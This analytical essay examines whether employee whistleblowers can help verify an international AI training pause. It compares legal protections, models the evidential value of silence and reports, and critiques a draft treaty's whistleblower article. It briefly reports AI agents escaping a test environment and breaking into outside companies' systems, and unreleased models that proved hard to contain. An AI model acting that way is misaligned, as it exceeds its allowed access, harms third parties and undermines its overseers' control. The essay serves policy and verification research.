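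Reporting a danger that breaks no law is harder. Only employees responsible for managing serious AI incidents may do it, and the danger must be a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. LawAI, a legal research group, says in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that it is unclear how many employees qualify. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill. A company that retaliates risks a state fine of only $10,000, though the employee can also sue for damages. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report, and a judge can order it to stop retaliating while the case continues.

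European protection is broader. Koivula and Koch explain that employees may choose whether to report to the company or a public authority, and that the Directive also protects relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation. An employee may go to the press if the authority fails to act within three months, if the public is in imminent danger, or if the authority appears to be colluding with the wrongdoer. The last condition would fit a breach of a pause ordered by the state, but the Directive excludes national security matters.

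The AI Act doesn't limit the size of training runs, so an employee could not report a broken pause as a breach of the Act. Hiding the run might be a breach, because developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. But it is unclear how far that duty applies to a model the developer never releases. Koivula and Koch are also unsure whether the Directive protects reports about risks from purely internal use.

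The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act, has an online tool for confidential reports (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, anyone who learned of a problem through their work may use it, including anonymously. An engineer in San Francisco or Hangzhou can therefore report to a foreign public authority, but the EU Whistleblower Directive protects them from retaliation only if EU law governs their working relationship.

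The United States still has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and it went to a committee. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's. Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by early January.

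Under Grassley's bill, an engineer could report a company for failing to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", even if it had broken no law. The engineer could argue this more easily if the company had said it was pausing because further training was dangerous. An engineer dismissed for reporting could win reinstatement and double back pay, but would have to complain to the Labor Department first. The engineer could go to court only if the department had not decided within 180 days. Until such a law passes, some staff may be able to use securities law. A developer that lied to investors about a pause might be committing fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission protects and rewards people who report securities fraud.

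### What AI staff have disclosed

American companies have other ways to keep staff quiet. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage for this change and say the law offered little protection.

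In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide it is safer to say nothing.

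Many more people signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026 that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development if necessary. Two days later it had 1,273 verified signatories, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026). But signing took much less courage than reporting an employer would, since Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

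Staff of Chinese developers seem not to have signed the petition. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* both describe the signatories as employees of those four American companies. A few people from elsewhere may have signed unnoticed. Engineers at Chinese companies such as Alibaba had little reason to petition the American government, so their absence is only weak evidence that they were afraid.

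Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is a better test, because he specialised in training new models and would have been well placed to notice an unannounced run. He had moved from OpenAI earlier in the year (Ramkumar, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears*), and he wrote publicly that both companies were gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Within two days, three senators were reportedly negotiating an AI safety bill prompted largely by his resignation (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

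Coxon's warning, however, did not reveal a hidden project. The Axios report *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, from November 24, 2026, is closer to what a verifier would need. It said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. This information about unreleased models came out while the companies were still deciding what to do with them. Neither company was breaking an agreement by having the models, so the sources had less to fear than someone exposing covert training would.

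OpenAI has also paused training, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies' systems in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No employee is known to have accused OpenAI of breaking that pause or Anthropic of breaking its own, which began only recently. These pauses are a weak test of employee reporting because neither company had promised a foreign government anything.

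### When the American government keeps the secret

The three laws would help far less if the US government had ordered the training. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The EU rules exclude national security. Grassley's bill protects only "lawful" acts, and giving classified information to someone without clearance is usually a crime.

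An engineer on a classified project could still report to an inspector general, who investigates complaints about a government agency, or to the congressional intelligence committees. Both are more independent than anyone a Chinese engineer could approach at home, and some committee members belong to the opposition party. But they also have to keep the information secret, so they might get the training stopped without a foreign verifier ever hearing of it.

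Telling the verifier directly could be a serious crime. The Espionage Act of 1917 allows life imprisonment, and in some cases death, for giving national defence information to a foreign government with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country. It has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Going to a journalist is also dangerous. In 2018 Reality Winner, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), was sentenced to five years and three months in prison for sending one classified report to a news website. China's normal sentencing range for supplying secrets or intelligence to foreigners starts at about the same length.

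American law is less severe if the training is not classified, but contact with a foreign government still carries risks. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government can bring up to 15 years in prison. Employees have immunity if they confidentially give a trade secret to American officials to report a suspected crime, but this does not cover giving it to a foreign verifier. Working under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general can also be an offence. Still, American law has nothing as broad as China's ban on supplying "intelligence". An engineer who said only that an unclassified training run had taken place, and gave no technical details, would probably risk dismissal and a lawsuit rather than prison.

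Open societies have kept much larger programmes secret. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most did not know what they were making. The American public learned of it when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. The Soviet government found out earlier, but through spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The project ran under wartime censorship, but even in peacetime the NSA ran PRISM, a programme for collecting data from American internet companies, for about six years before the contractor Edward Snowden exposed it in 2013. That is only slightly shorter than the roughly eight years before the I-Soon files exposed Chinese state hacking.

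Snowden's disclosures had consequences that the I-Soon files are not known to have had in China. In 2015 an American appeals court ruled that another programme he had revealed, the bulk collection of phone records, was illegal, and Congress voted to end it. Snowden had to flee, asked about 20 countries for asylum and ended up in Russia. In this respect an American may be worse off than a Chinese engineer, who could hope for asylum in several rich democracies if they managed to leave China.

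### Washington's closer involvement with AI developers

American AI companies and the government drew closer in 2026, which may put more work outside the ordinary protections. In August the White House gave a few technology companies the outline of a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models but didn't publish the details. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates asked for the details to be released and that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to obtain them.

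Officials who review models before release might discover a company's breach of a pause, and their review does not make the training classified. But because of the secrecy, an engineer whose manager claimed that Washington had approved an exception to the pause could not look up the terms, much like the engineer in Hangzhou who can't check with a ministry. Federal officials who had worked closely with the company might also be less eager to investigate it. An American engineer could instead report to California's attorney general, who does not answer to the president. SB 53 lets the attorney general pass reports to state and federal bodies, but it mentions no foreign recipient and requires strong consideration of national security risks.

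Military work would restrict staff more. Classified projects require security clearances, which normally go only to citizens. Moving a training run into such a project would exclude many of the foreign engineers at American companies, who could otherwise go home and report it. Foreign staff are also vulnerable on ordinary projects. A dismissed engineer on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave, which is fairly similar to the rules in the Emirates.

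So far, however, staff have been able to oppose the government openly. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter accusing the Department of War of trying to divide AI companies over limits on military use, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported. Staff of DeepSeek and Alibaba seem very unlikely to publish a similar joint letter about the Chinese military.

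### How large the difference is

The difference between open and authoritarian states is therefore one of degree. It depends on how tightly the training is kept secret, whether an employee can report to someone independent of the violator, and whether the employee is free to leave. These factors don't always match the type of government. A Canadian researcher in Abu Dhabi who can fly home may find it easier to expose a breach than an American citizen with a security clearance.

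For an ordinary private developer, employee reporting probably still works much better in open societies than in authoritarian states. Coxon criticised two of the world's most powerful AI companies under his own name, and colleagues who still worked there agreed with him in public. The Huawei employee who apparently wrote about Pangu had to stay anonymous. An American engineer can also inform a foreign verifier through the press, without contacting it directly. China's censors can keep a similar story out of the Chinese press, and an engineer who takes it abroad risks years in prison.

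This evidence covers only people who speak, and censorship hides some Chinese attempts, so counting known disclosures would exaggerate the gap between China and open societies. The Volkswagen case shows that employees who are free to report may still not do so. For classified training, the gap may be small during the few months that matter. An American leak might eventually lead to hearings, lawsuits and a change of policy, but PRISM had been running for six years before any of that began.

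## What silence, signed statements and reports prove

Scher and Thiergart write that human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews, can add confidence that no secret development is taking place. Silence from employees adds confidence only if a breach would probably have led someone to speak. If staff would keep quiet whether or not their employer was cheating, a verifier who hears no reports of covert training in the first six months of a pause knows no more than at the start.

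According to *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, organisations tend to underestimate covert activity by their own staff because they treat an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Silence can be evidence of absence, but its strength depends on two probabilities.

### The odds rule

The calculation is easiest with odds, which here means the chance of a breach divided by the chance of compliance. A 20% chance of a breach is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

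odds of a breach after silence = prior odds × P(silence if breach) / P(silence if compliant)

P(silence if breach) is the chance that the verifier hears nothing when the state is breaking the pause. P(silence if compliant) is the chance that the verifier hears nothing when the state is keeping it. This second probability is slightly below 1, because someone may report a breach that never happened. If the two are equal, silence should not change the verifier's estimate of whether the state is cheating.

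The figures below are illustrative. Before the period begins, the verifier thinks there is a 20% chance of a breach.

| | Open state | Closed state | Closed state where danger deters false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a report if there is a breach | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a false report if there is none | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Chance of a breach after silence | 7% | 19% | 19% |
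| Chance of a breach after a report | 90% | 56% | 93% |

In the open state, silence has a probability of 0.30 if there is a breach and 0.98 if there is none. Silence therefore lowers the odds of a breach from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.30/0.98, or about 0.077, which is a 7% chance. In the closed state, where the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.99, the verifier learns almost nothing from silence, because the odds fall only to 0.25 × 0.95/0.99, or about 0.24, which is a 19% chance.

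If a breach continued throughout and the chance of a report stayed the same in each period, the closed state would need 29 silent periods in a row to reassure the verifier as much as one silent period in the open state. With six-month periods, that would take 14.5 years.

The 0.05 figure is not especially pessimistic, since the Soviet defection rate gave about 2.4% for a six-month run with 300 informed staff. The 0.70 figure may well be too optimistic. If breaches in the open state came to light as often as frauds at large American companies, about a third of the time, silence would lower the chance of a breach only to about 15%.

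A violator can also influence these probabilities. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses a game in which an inspector has fewer visits than periods to cover, while the other side counts the visits and chooses when to cheat. A government planning covert training can likewise choose the time, site and staff that make a report least likely. The verifier should therefore estimate the chance that someone would report a breach planned by a careful government, which may be much lower than the chance for an average breach.

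### What a report adds

The verifier applies the same rule to a report, using the chances of a report instead of silence. In the closed state, a report is five times as likely if there is a breach (0.05 against 0.01), so the odds of a breach rise from 0.25 to 1.25, a probability of 56%. If fear of prison cuts the chance of a false report to 0.001, a report is 50 times as likely if there is a breach, and the probability of a breach rises to 93%, slightly higher than in the open state.

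So the main weakness of employee evidence in closed states is that silence proves little. A report from Hangzhou could be as convincing as one from San Francisco, but with these figures the verifier would receive no report in 19 out of 20 breaches.

Danger makes a report more convincing only if it deters liars more than it deters honest people. There is some reason to think it does, since someone acting on conscience may accept a risk that someone hoping for money would not. Beri and Baker found that at least 87% of the whistleblowers in their sample had apparently moral reasons for reporting, though often alongside others. But a sample of famous whistleblowers can't show how many people make false accusations. Only 13% of the sample reported anonymously, while in China most reports would probably have to be anonymous, and the verifier would then know little about the whistleblower's motives.

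A second report helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each report is five times as likely when there is a breach as when there isn't, two independent reports would raise the chance of a breach from 20% to 86%.

### Curveball and the rate of false reports

One of the most damaging false reports of recent decades came from a man who said he had escaped a closed state. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom intelligence agencies code-named Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built laboratories on trucks to make biological weapons. The Germans gave American intelligence almost 100 reports of his claims but would not let its officers question him.

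Colin Powell included the story in his 2003 speech to the UN Security Council and said other sources supported it. American intelligence had already labelled one of those sources a fabricator. Satellite pictures showed a wall where the trucks supposedly left their building, but analysts explained the wall as Iraqi deception. After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories, and the CIA withdrew the reports in 2004. In 2011 Janabi told The Guardian that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

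Under the odds rule, the Americans needed to ask how likely they were to hear such a story if the trucks did not exist. It was fairly likely, because many Iraqi exiles wanted Saddam gone and a man seeking asylum had a reason to seem important. If the chance of a false report in the closed state is 0.05 instead of 0.01, it equals the chance of a true one, and a report leaves the verifier's estimate unchanged at 20%.

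The danger of reporting, which supposedly keeps false reports rare, also applies mainly to people still in the country. An engineer in Hangzhou risks prison for writing to a verifier, but a former engineer in Vancouver with a grudge against the Party risks much less and might gain asylum. A verifier should therefore assume a different rate of false reports for each kind of source. It should also allow for false reports from rival companies and foreign intelligence agencies, since either may want a particular developer investigated.

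Some measures that encourage honest reports also encourage false ones. Baker and colleagues warn that financial rewards could tempt employees to invent allegations, and suggest paying only for those a verifier can confirm independently. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) looks for a way to protect anonymity by letting any one informant deny having reported, while keeping the reports useful to auditors. These aims conflict because a report that might have had some other cause is easier to deny but is weaker evidence of a breach.

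AI may raise the false-report rate further, because anyone can use it to forge plausible training logs or chat messages. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, predicts that AI will flood the information environment with disinformation and noise, and argues that this makes human sources more important. This seems right for a source the verifier can meet and question, but easier forgery makes an anonymous message with a file attached weaker evidence.

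The best protection is a detail that the verifier can check. A report that names a building, a month and a number of chips lets inspectors look for themselves, if the agreement gives them access. Curveball's account contained such a detail, but the analysts believed him even though they had the photograph of the wall that contradicted it.

### Statements that everyone signs

The same test applies to signed statements. It compares the chance that staff would sign during a breach with the chance that they would sign if there were none. If officials order everyone to sign and everyone obeys, both chances are 1, so the odds stay at 0.25 however many people sign.

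Signatures are stronger evidence when employees are informed and free to refuse. Suppose five employees know what the chips are doing, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing to sign if there is a breach and a 1% chance if there is none. The chance that all five sign is then 33% if there is a breach and 95% if there is none. If the estimated chance of a breach was 20% beforehand, their signatures would lower it to about 8%, nearly as much as silence does in the open state. If managers arranged that only one of the five knew about the training, the signatures would lower it only to 17%.

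A verifier needs to know who chose the people who signed a statement, what they could see and what happens to those who refuse. Scher suggests teaching researchers the rules and how to report a breach, partly because this would strengthen attestations. It would help with an engineer who mistakenly thinks a run is an authorised exception, but not with one who is afraid.

A refusal to sign is harder to interpret. An engineer may refuse because of a pay dispute or because signing anything for foreigners feels dangerous. Iraqi scientists with no weapons to hide similarly refused private interviews. A refusal may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems in a country where almost everyone signs.

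Coerced attestations prove nothing, but they may slightly raise the chance that an engineer later reports a breach. An engineer who has to sign a statement about the training limit at least learns that there is one.

### How much detection deters cheating

Verification can work by deterring violations, even if it catches no one. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues list deterrence among verification's purposes, along with detecting breaches and letting honest parties show that they are honest. They plan for a "covert adversary", a government that keeps the rules only to the extent that it might be caught breaking them.

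Suppose such a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if the others find out, for example through sanctions. If the probability of detection is p, its expected gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when p is below G/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 20%.

In the illustrative open state, staff reports alone would give a 70% chance of detection, far above the 20% threshold. In the closed state they would give 5%, so satellites, chip tracking, intercepted messages and other independent methods must make up the difference. If those methods have a combined detection chance of x, the overall chance is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − x), which reaches 0.20 when x is about 16%. Employee reports would therefore lower the detection chance required from the other methods only from 20% to about 16%.

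The result depends heavily on the stakes. If a government expected to gain as much from secretly training the strongest model as it would lose if discovered, G would equal L and the threshold would be 50%. The other methods would then have to supply about 47%.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds a threshold of about 32% in an example where a finding takes about 31 months on average. Together, these figures imply that a violator needs to stay hidden for roughly a year. At that threshold, according to the paper, a government that cheats anyway still succeeds about 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the verifier would need findings to come after about five months on average, but faster detection can, by the paper's account, be so burdensome that states refuse to join.

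The longer a breach lasts, the more likely it is to be detected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar rule to companies that handle personal data. In its example, one audit has a 32% chance of finding a given fault, and three yearly audits have a 69% chance. A secret programme that runs for years faces many such checks, but a three-month training run might face only one.

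### Whether other methods can fill the gap

Finding 16% elsewhere may be hard, because satellites could contribute very little against a careful breach of a strict pause. They reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and 1,000 would pass it in a month.

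Records of chip sales cover more. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had located the data centres for only 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large ones. A verifier who knows who owns a chip may still not know where it is or how it is being used.

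The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much AI computing power China could hide under a deal the group designed. According to the estimate, quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a competent effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain. But even 0.1% of 20.2 million chips is about 20,000 chips.

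The 16% calculation also assumes that staff reporting and other detection methods fail independently. They may fail together because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. A government that splits its training among small buildings to avoid satellites may also reduce the number of witnesses at each one. But a chip monitor may help even if a violator can evade it, because the specialists who defeat it become extra witnesses.

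The 5% from staff could also be too high because L is the loss when others find out and act, and a report that leaves the verifier only 56% sure may not lead to sanctions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges a similar simplification in its own model, which treats cheating as all or nothing and assumes that any detection ends the agreement. In practice, there would be a range of suspicious acts, such as refusing one inspection, and governments would disagree about how to respond.

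Deterrence also depends on how likely a potential violator thinks a leak is. Scher and colleagues expect the possibility of whistleblowing to discourage cheating, since people on a secret project may fear the AI they are building. But a government that trusts its surveillance and its vetted engineers may put the chance of a leak at 1% when it is really 5%, and so cheat when an accurate estimate would have deterred it.

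### Fewer human witnesses

All these figures will get worse as AI does more of the research. Suppose that 300 people know about a covert run, and that each is equally likely to report it, independently of the others. A 70% chance of at least one report then means that each person has about a 0.4% chance of reporting. If that stays the same while the team shrinks, the open state loses most of its advantage:

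| People who know | Chance of a report, open state | Chance of a breach after silence, open state | Chance of a report, closed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70% | 7% | 5% |
| 100 | 33% | 15% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 11% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4% | 20% | 0.2% |

With 30 people, silence in the open state provides about as little evidence of a pause as silence in the closed state did with 300. American openness would then do little to help either side, so treaty negotiators could not rely on it to balance Chinese secrecy.

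Each member of a small team would probably understand more of the project than a member of a large one, and might feel more responsible for it. But investigators would have fewer suspects to question after a leak, and the organiser could choose only the most loyal engineers. On balance, the table probably overstates the chance that someone in a small team would report, especially in a closed state.

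Automated research could also shrink the training run itself. Scher cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size, and an AI system might be able to do research on one without any human staff. If that research produced a more efficient way to train, a later covert run would need fewer chips and so fewer technicians.

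AI systems might replace some of the lost witnesses. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with a breach and try to report it. A violator could remove this behaviour or never build it in, but the people who did so would know about the breach and could report it themselves. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. Both ideas would work best at developers the verifier already knows about, because in a secret data centre the violator would choose which AI systems to use and what they could send out.

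## Ways to protect staff who report against their own state

Researchers have proposed making staff more willing to report covert training by giving them a safe place to talk, legal protection, money or a new home abroad. Most of these proposals need help from the host, the government whose developers the verifier is checking, and that government may be the one cheating.

Without that help, a verifier can offer little. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers training runs spread over many small sites, which need more people than a run in one secure building. It rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private groups but low against states, because one country's programme can't easily reach insiders in another country's project.

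### Scheduled visits to the verifier

An engineer under surveillance can't rely on encrypted messages. TLS secures connections to ordinary websites, a VPN sends traffic through another server, and Tor passes it through several relays to hide who is talking to whom. All three protect a message only while it crosses the internet, so a camera behind the engineer's desk can still capture it, as can hidden software that records what the engineer types before the laptop encrypts it.

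Baker and colleagues propose that employees talk to the verifier in person, in a building the verifier has secured, perhaps an office near the developer's. An engineer who went there alone would attract attention, so the agreement would require the developer to send all relevant staff at regular intervals. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so neither attendance nor the length of a visit would identify a whistleblower.

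Inside, the employee uses a computer to read the employer's declarations about the employee's work. Representatives of the developer and the verifier supervise but can't see the screen, so the verifier can't read private code and the developer can't watch what the employee is checking. The verifier also takes a hash from the computer, which is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. By comparing this hash with the hash of the declaration made elsewhere, the verifier can tell whether the developer has shown its staff an honest version and everyone else a false one.

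The employee then answers questions that both sides have agreed on in advance. The employee may describe a breach in general terms and say where to look, but may not hand over models, data or code. Afterwards, the developer can ask its staff whether the verifier pressed them for trade secrets.

That last safeguard is also a weakness, because an employer who may ask what the questions were can easily ask how the engineer answered them. To keep a report secret, the engineer would have to lie to a manager or a police officer. The building is also hard to secure. In 1985 the United States stopped work on its new Moscow embassy after finding that Soviet builders had hidden listening devices in the structure. The verifier would also have to search visitors for recorders, since a frightened employee might carry one to prove they had said nothing wrong.

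### One round with 300 employees

Suppose a Chinese developer lists 300 relevant employees, and the verifier has five rooms that can each take 12 half-hour visits a day, so the round takes five working days. One engineer reads a declaration that a cluster of 4,000 chips was used throughout October to answer users' questions. The engineer knows the cluster was training a new model, tells the interviewer, names the building, and leaves after half an hour like everyone else.

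If inspectors go to the building on Thursday, officials will suspect the 180 people who had visited by then. If inspectors wait until the round is over, any of the 300 could be the source, and a delay of a few days matters little when a training run lasts several months. Inspecting some sites after every round, whether or not anyone has reported anything, would better hide the link between a report and an inspection. But officials will mainly suspect the people who knew about the run. If only 20 of the 300 knew, officials have only 20 people to question, even if every visit is the same length.

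Visits also have to be frequent. With a round every six months, a three-month run could begin and end between two rounds. Monthly rounds would give each employee about three chances to report it, and would take 150 hours of interviews a month.

In the earlier deterrence example, a 20% chance of detection was enough to stop a government from cheating, but staff in a closed state supplied only 5%. With 300 informed people, that 5% means that each has about a 0.017% chance of reporting. The visits would have to raise this figure by very different amounts, depending on how many of the people attending know about the breach:

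| Informed people who attend | Chance that each must report, for 20% detection | Increase over 0.017% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.07% | About 4 times |
| 100 | 0.2% | About 13 times |
| 20 | 1.1% | About 65 times |
| 5 | 4.4% | About 250 times |

Private interviews might well make frightened staff four times as likely to speak, but a 65-fold increase among carefully chosen, loyal staff is much harder to believe. The host state also decides how many people know about a violation.

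### Missing staff and impostors

The simplest way for a host to defeat the visits is to leave the secret team off the list. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the list with publications and social media, and checking whether the number of people in each role is normal. Verifiers could start with Chinese developers' own papers. Scher and colleagues counted 199 authors on the DeepSeek-V3 paper, 177 contributors to Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 authors on the Kimi K2 paper. If 12 of the 199 were missing from DeepSeek's list, the verifier could ask where they work now. In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues would also let verifiers track where researchers with relevant experience work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 such researchers worldwide, few enough to make this practical.

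A developer could also send a colleague it trusts in place of an engineer who might talk. The interviewer might catch the impostor by asking something that anyone in that job would know, such as how the cluster recovers when a chip fails during training. The other interviewees are probably a better check. Any of them could mention that the person at the next desk moved to an unnamed project in the spring, or that the man who came on Tuesday isn't the head of infrastructure. They could report this without knowing anything about the training run, so the host would have to keep many people quiet who aren't part of the secret.

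This check fails if the secret team never worked at a known developer. A military institute could hire new graduates who have published nothing, so no one would be missing from any list. But the institute might still need rare specialists. If the agreement included monitoring devices on chips, it would probably need hardware security researchers to defeat them. Baker and colleagues interviewed one academic who estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 such researchers, and another who estimated that Europe has at least 200. If China has similarly few, the verifier could ask to see most of them.

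Large suppliers have too many employees for everyone to visit an office every month. The chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each employ around 100,000 people. Baker and colleagues would invite mainly the most relevant staff and let others report through Tor if nobody is watching them closely. Tor might suit a technician who installs servers, but it is unlikely to suit a lead researcher, who would probably be watched more closely.

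### The whistleblower article in the draft agreement

Visits give employees a chance to speak but do little to protect them afterwards. Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to protect them, but existing nuclear agreements offer no model for it. They note that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the inspection rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency protect an informant whose own government retaliates.

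Article X of the agreement covers employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who in good faith provide credible information about a breach. It also covers relatives and close associates whom the report puts at risk. Governments must prevent dismissal, threats, prosecution, imprisonment and restrictions on movement, so a retaliatory exit ban would break the agreement. Contracts that forbid such reports would be void. If a government mistreated a whistleblower, the Executive Council could order extra monitoring, make the government give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

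This could help even if the covert training remained unproven, because an engineer's disappearance may be easier to prove than what a cluster was computing. The host would probably claim that the arrest had another cause, such as bribery, and the article leaves open who must prove the motive. California's law already puts that burden on companies accused of retaliating. A treaty could put it on governments, but someone other than the host's courts would have to judge the case.

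Another part of Article X could expose whistleblowers, because it requires the body that receives their reports to pass everything, unfiltered, to the United States and China. An engineer who reported a state-ordered breach through this channel could therefore be informing the state that ordered it. The body must protect whistleblowers' identities, but a report that names a building and a month may identify its author if only 20 people knew those details. The article also protects people who report directly to a member government, so a Chinese engineer would do better to report to the US government. The drafters could fix the problem by exempting whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule.

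The verifier may also be unable to act on the report. A challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, requires consensus on the Executive Council. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so China could veto an inspection on its own territory. *Article X*, a treaty version of the same text, requires only a majority, but with two members both would still have to agree. After approval, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. In that time, staff could delete the training logs but would struggle to remove 4,000 chips unseen.

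### Asylum for those who can leave

Article X also requires governments to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or other protection, give them safe-conduct travel papers and help arrange the journey. The United States has passed similar measures before. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Beri and Baker suggest using the S visa, which the United States gives to foreign informants. Scher and colleagues say the 1951 Refugee Convention may need an amendment to ensure that people persecuted for reporting an AI breach qualify as refugees.

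Asylum can't help an engineer who can't leave the country, and China's leading AI staff need permission to travel. Safe-conduct papers work only if border officers honour them, and if the state ordered the breach, those officers work for the violator. An engineer could instead ask for protection during a scheduled visit and refuse to leave the building. The Chinese physicist Fang Lizhi and his wife did something similar in June 1989, when they took refuge in the American embassy in Beijing and stayed for about a year before China let them go abroad. The verifier would get a full account from the engineer, but the engineer's parents would still be unprotected, and the host state might stop the visits.

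Harack and colleagues consider holding the conversations at a neutral site and offering whistleblowers and their families permanent refuge in a non-aligned country. If the site were abroad and the families came too, whistleblowers would not have to get anyone across the border after reporting. But if each of the 300 employees brought two relatives, their government would have to let 900 people leave in every round. A government that restricts holiday travel by executives' children is very unlikely to agree to this.

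### Rewards when there is no fine to share

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their reports, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, as Scher notes. Beri and Baker recommend a similar programme for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage because the staff may be giving up very well-paid careers. Money seems to have motivated 27% of the whistleblowers they studied, although only four of the 30 used official procedures that could have paid them. The reward must be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise, a company and an employee could arrange a breach, report it, pay the fine out of the reward and split the rest.

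This model doesn't fit a state-ordered breach, since the verifier is unlikely to collect a fine from the Chinese government and would have to pay a fixed sum from its own budget. The payment would also put an engineer in China in more danger, because foreign funding can help make supplying information count as espionage under Chinese law. Scher and colleagues mention rewards as a possible addition to their agreement but warn that governments may see rewards as paying citizens to defect.

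Rewards make more sense for people the host can't easily reach, such as an engineer who has already emigrated or a broker in Singapore who shipped the cooling equipment. But they attract a lot of useless reports. Beri and Baker report that the SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers, and that critics consider its office of 30 to 50 people far too small. A true report of a three-month training run could easily wait in a queue until the run was over.

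### Interviews and orders from leaders

Scher and colleagues propose letting American and Chinese interviewers question researchers from the other country. The researchers' own government could oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct, a safeguard that Scher's later catalogue also includes. But if a government official can hear the answers, an engineer who exposes a state-ordered breach does so in front of the state that ordered it. Even an optional observer may soon become compulsory in practice, since most Iraqi scientists refused to meet UN inspectors unless an official was present or the interview was recorded.

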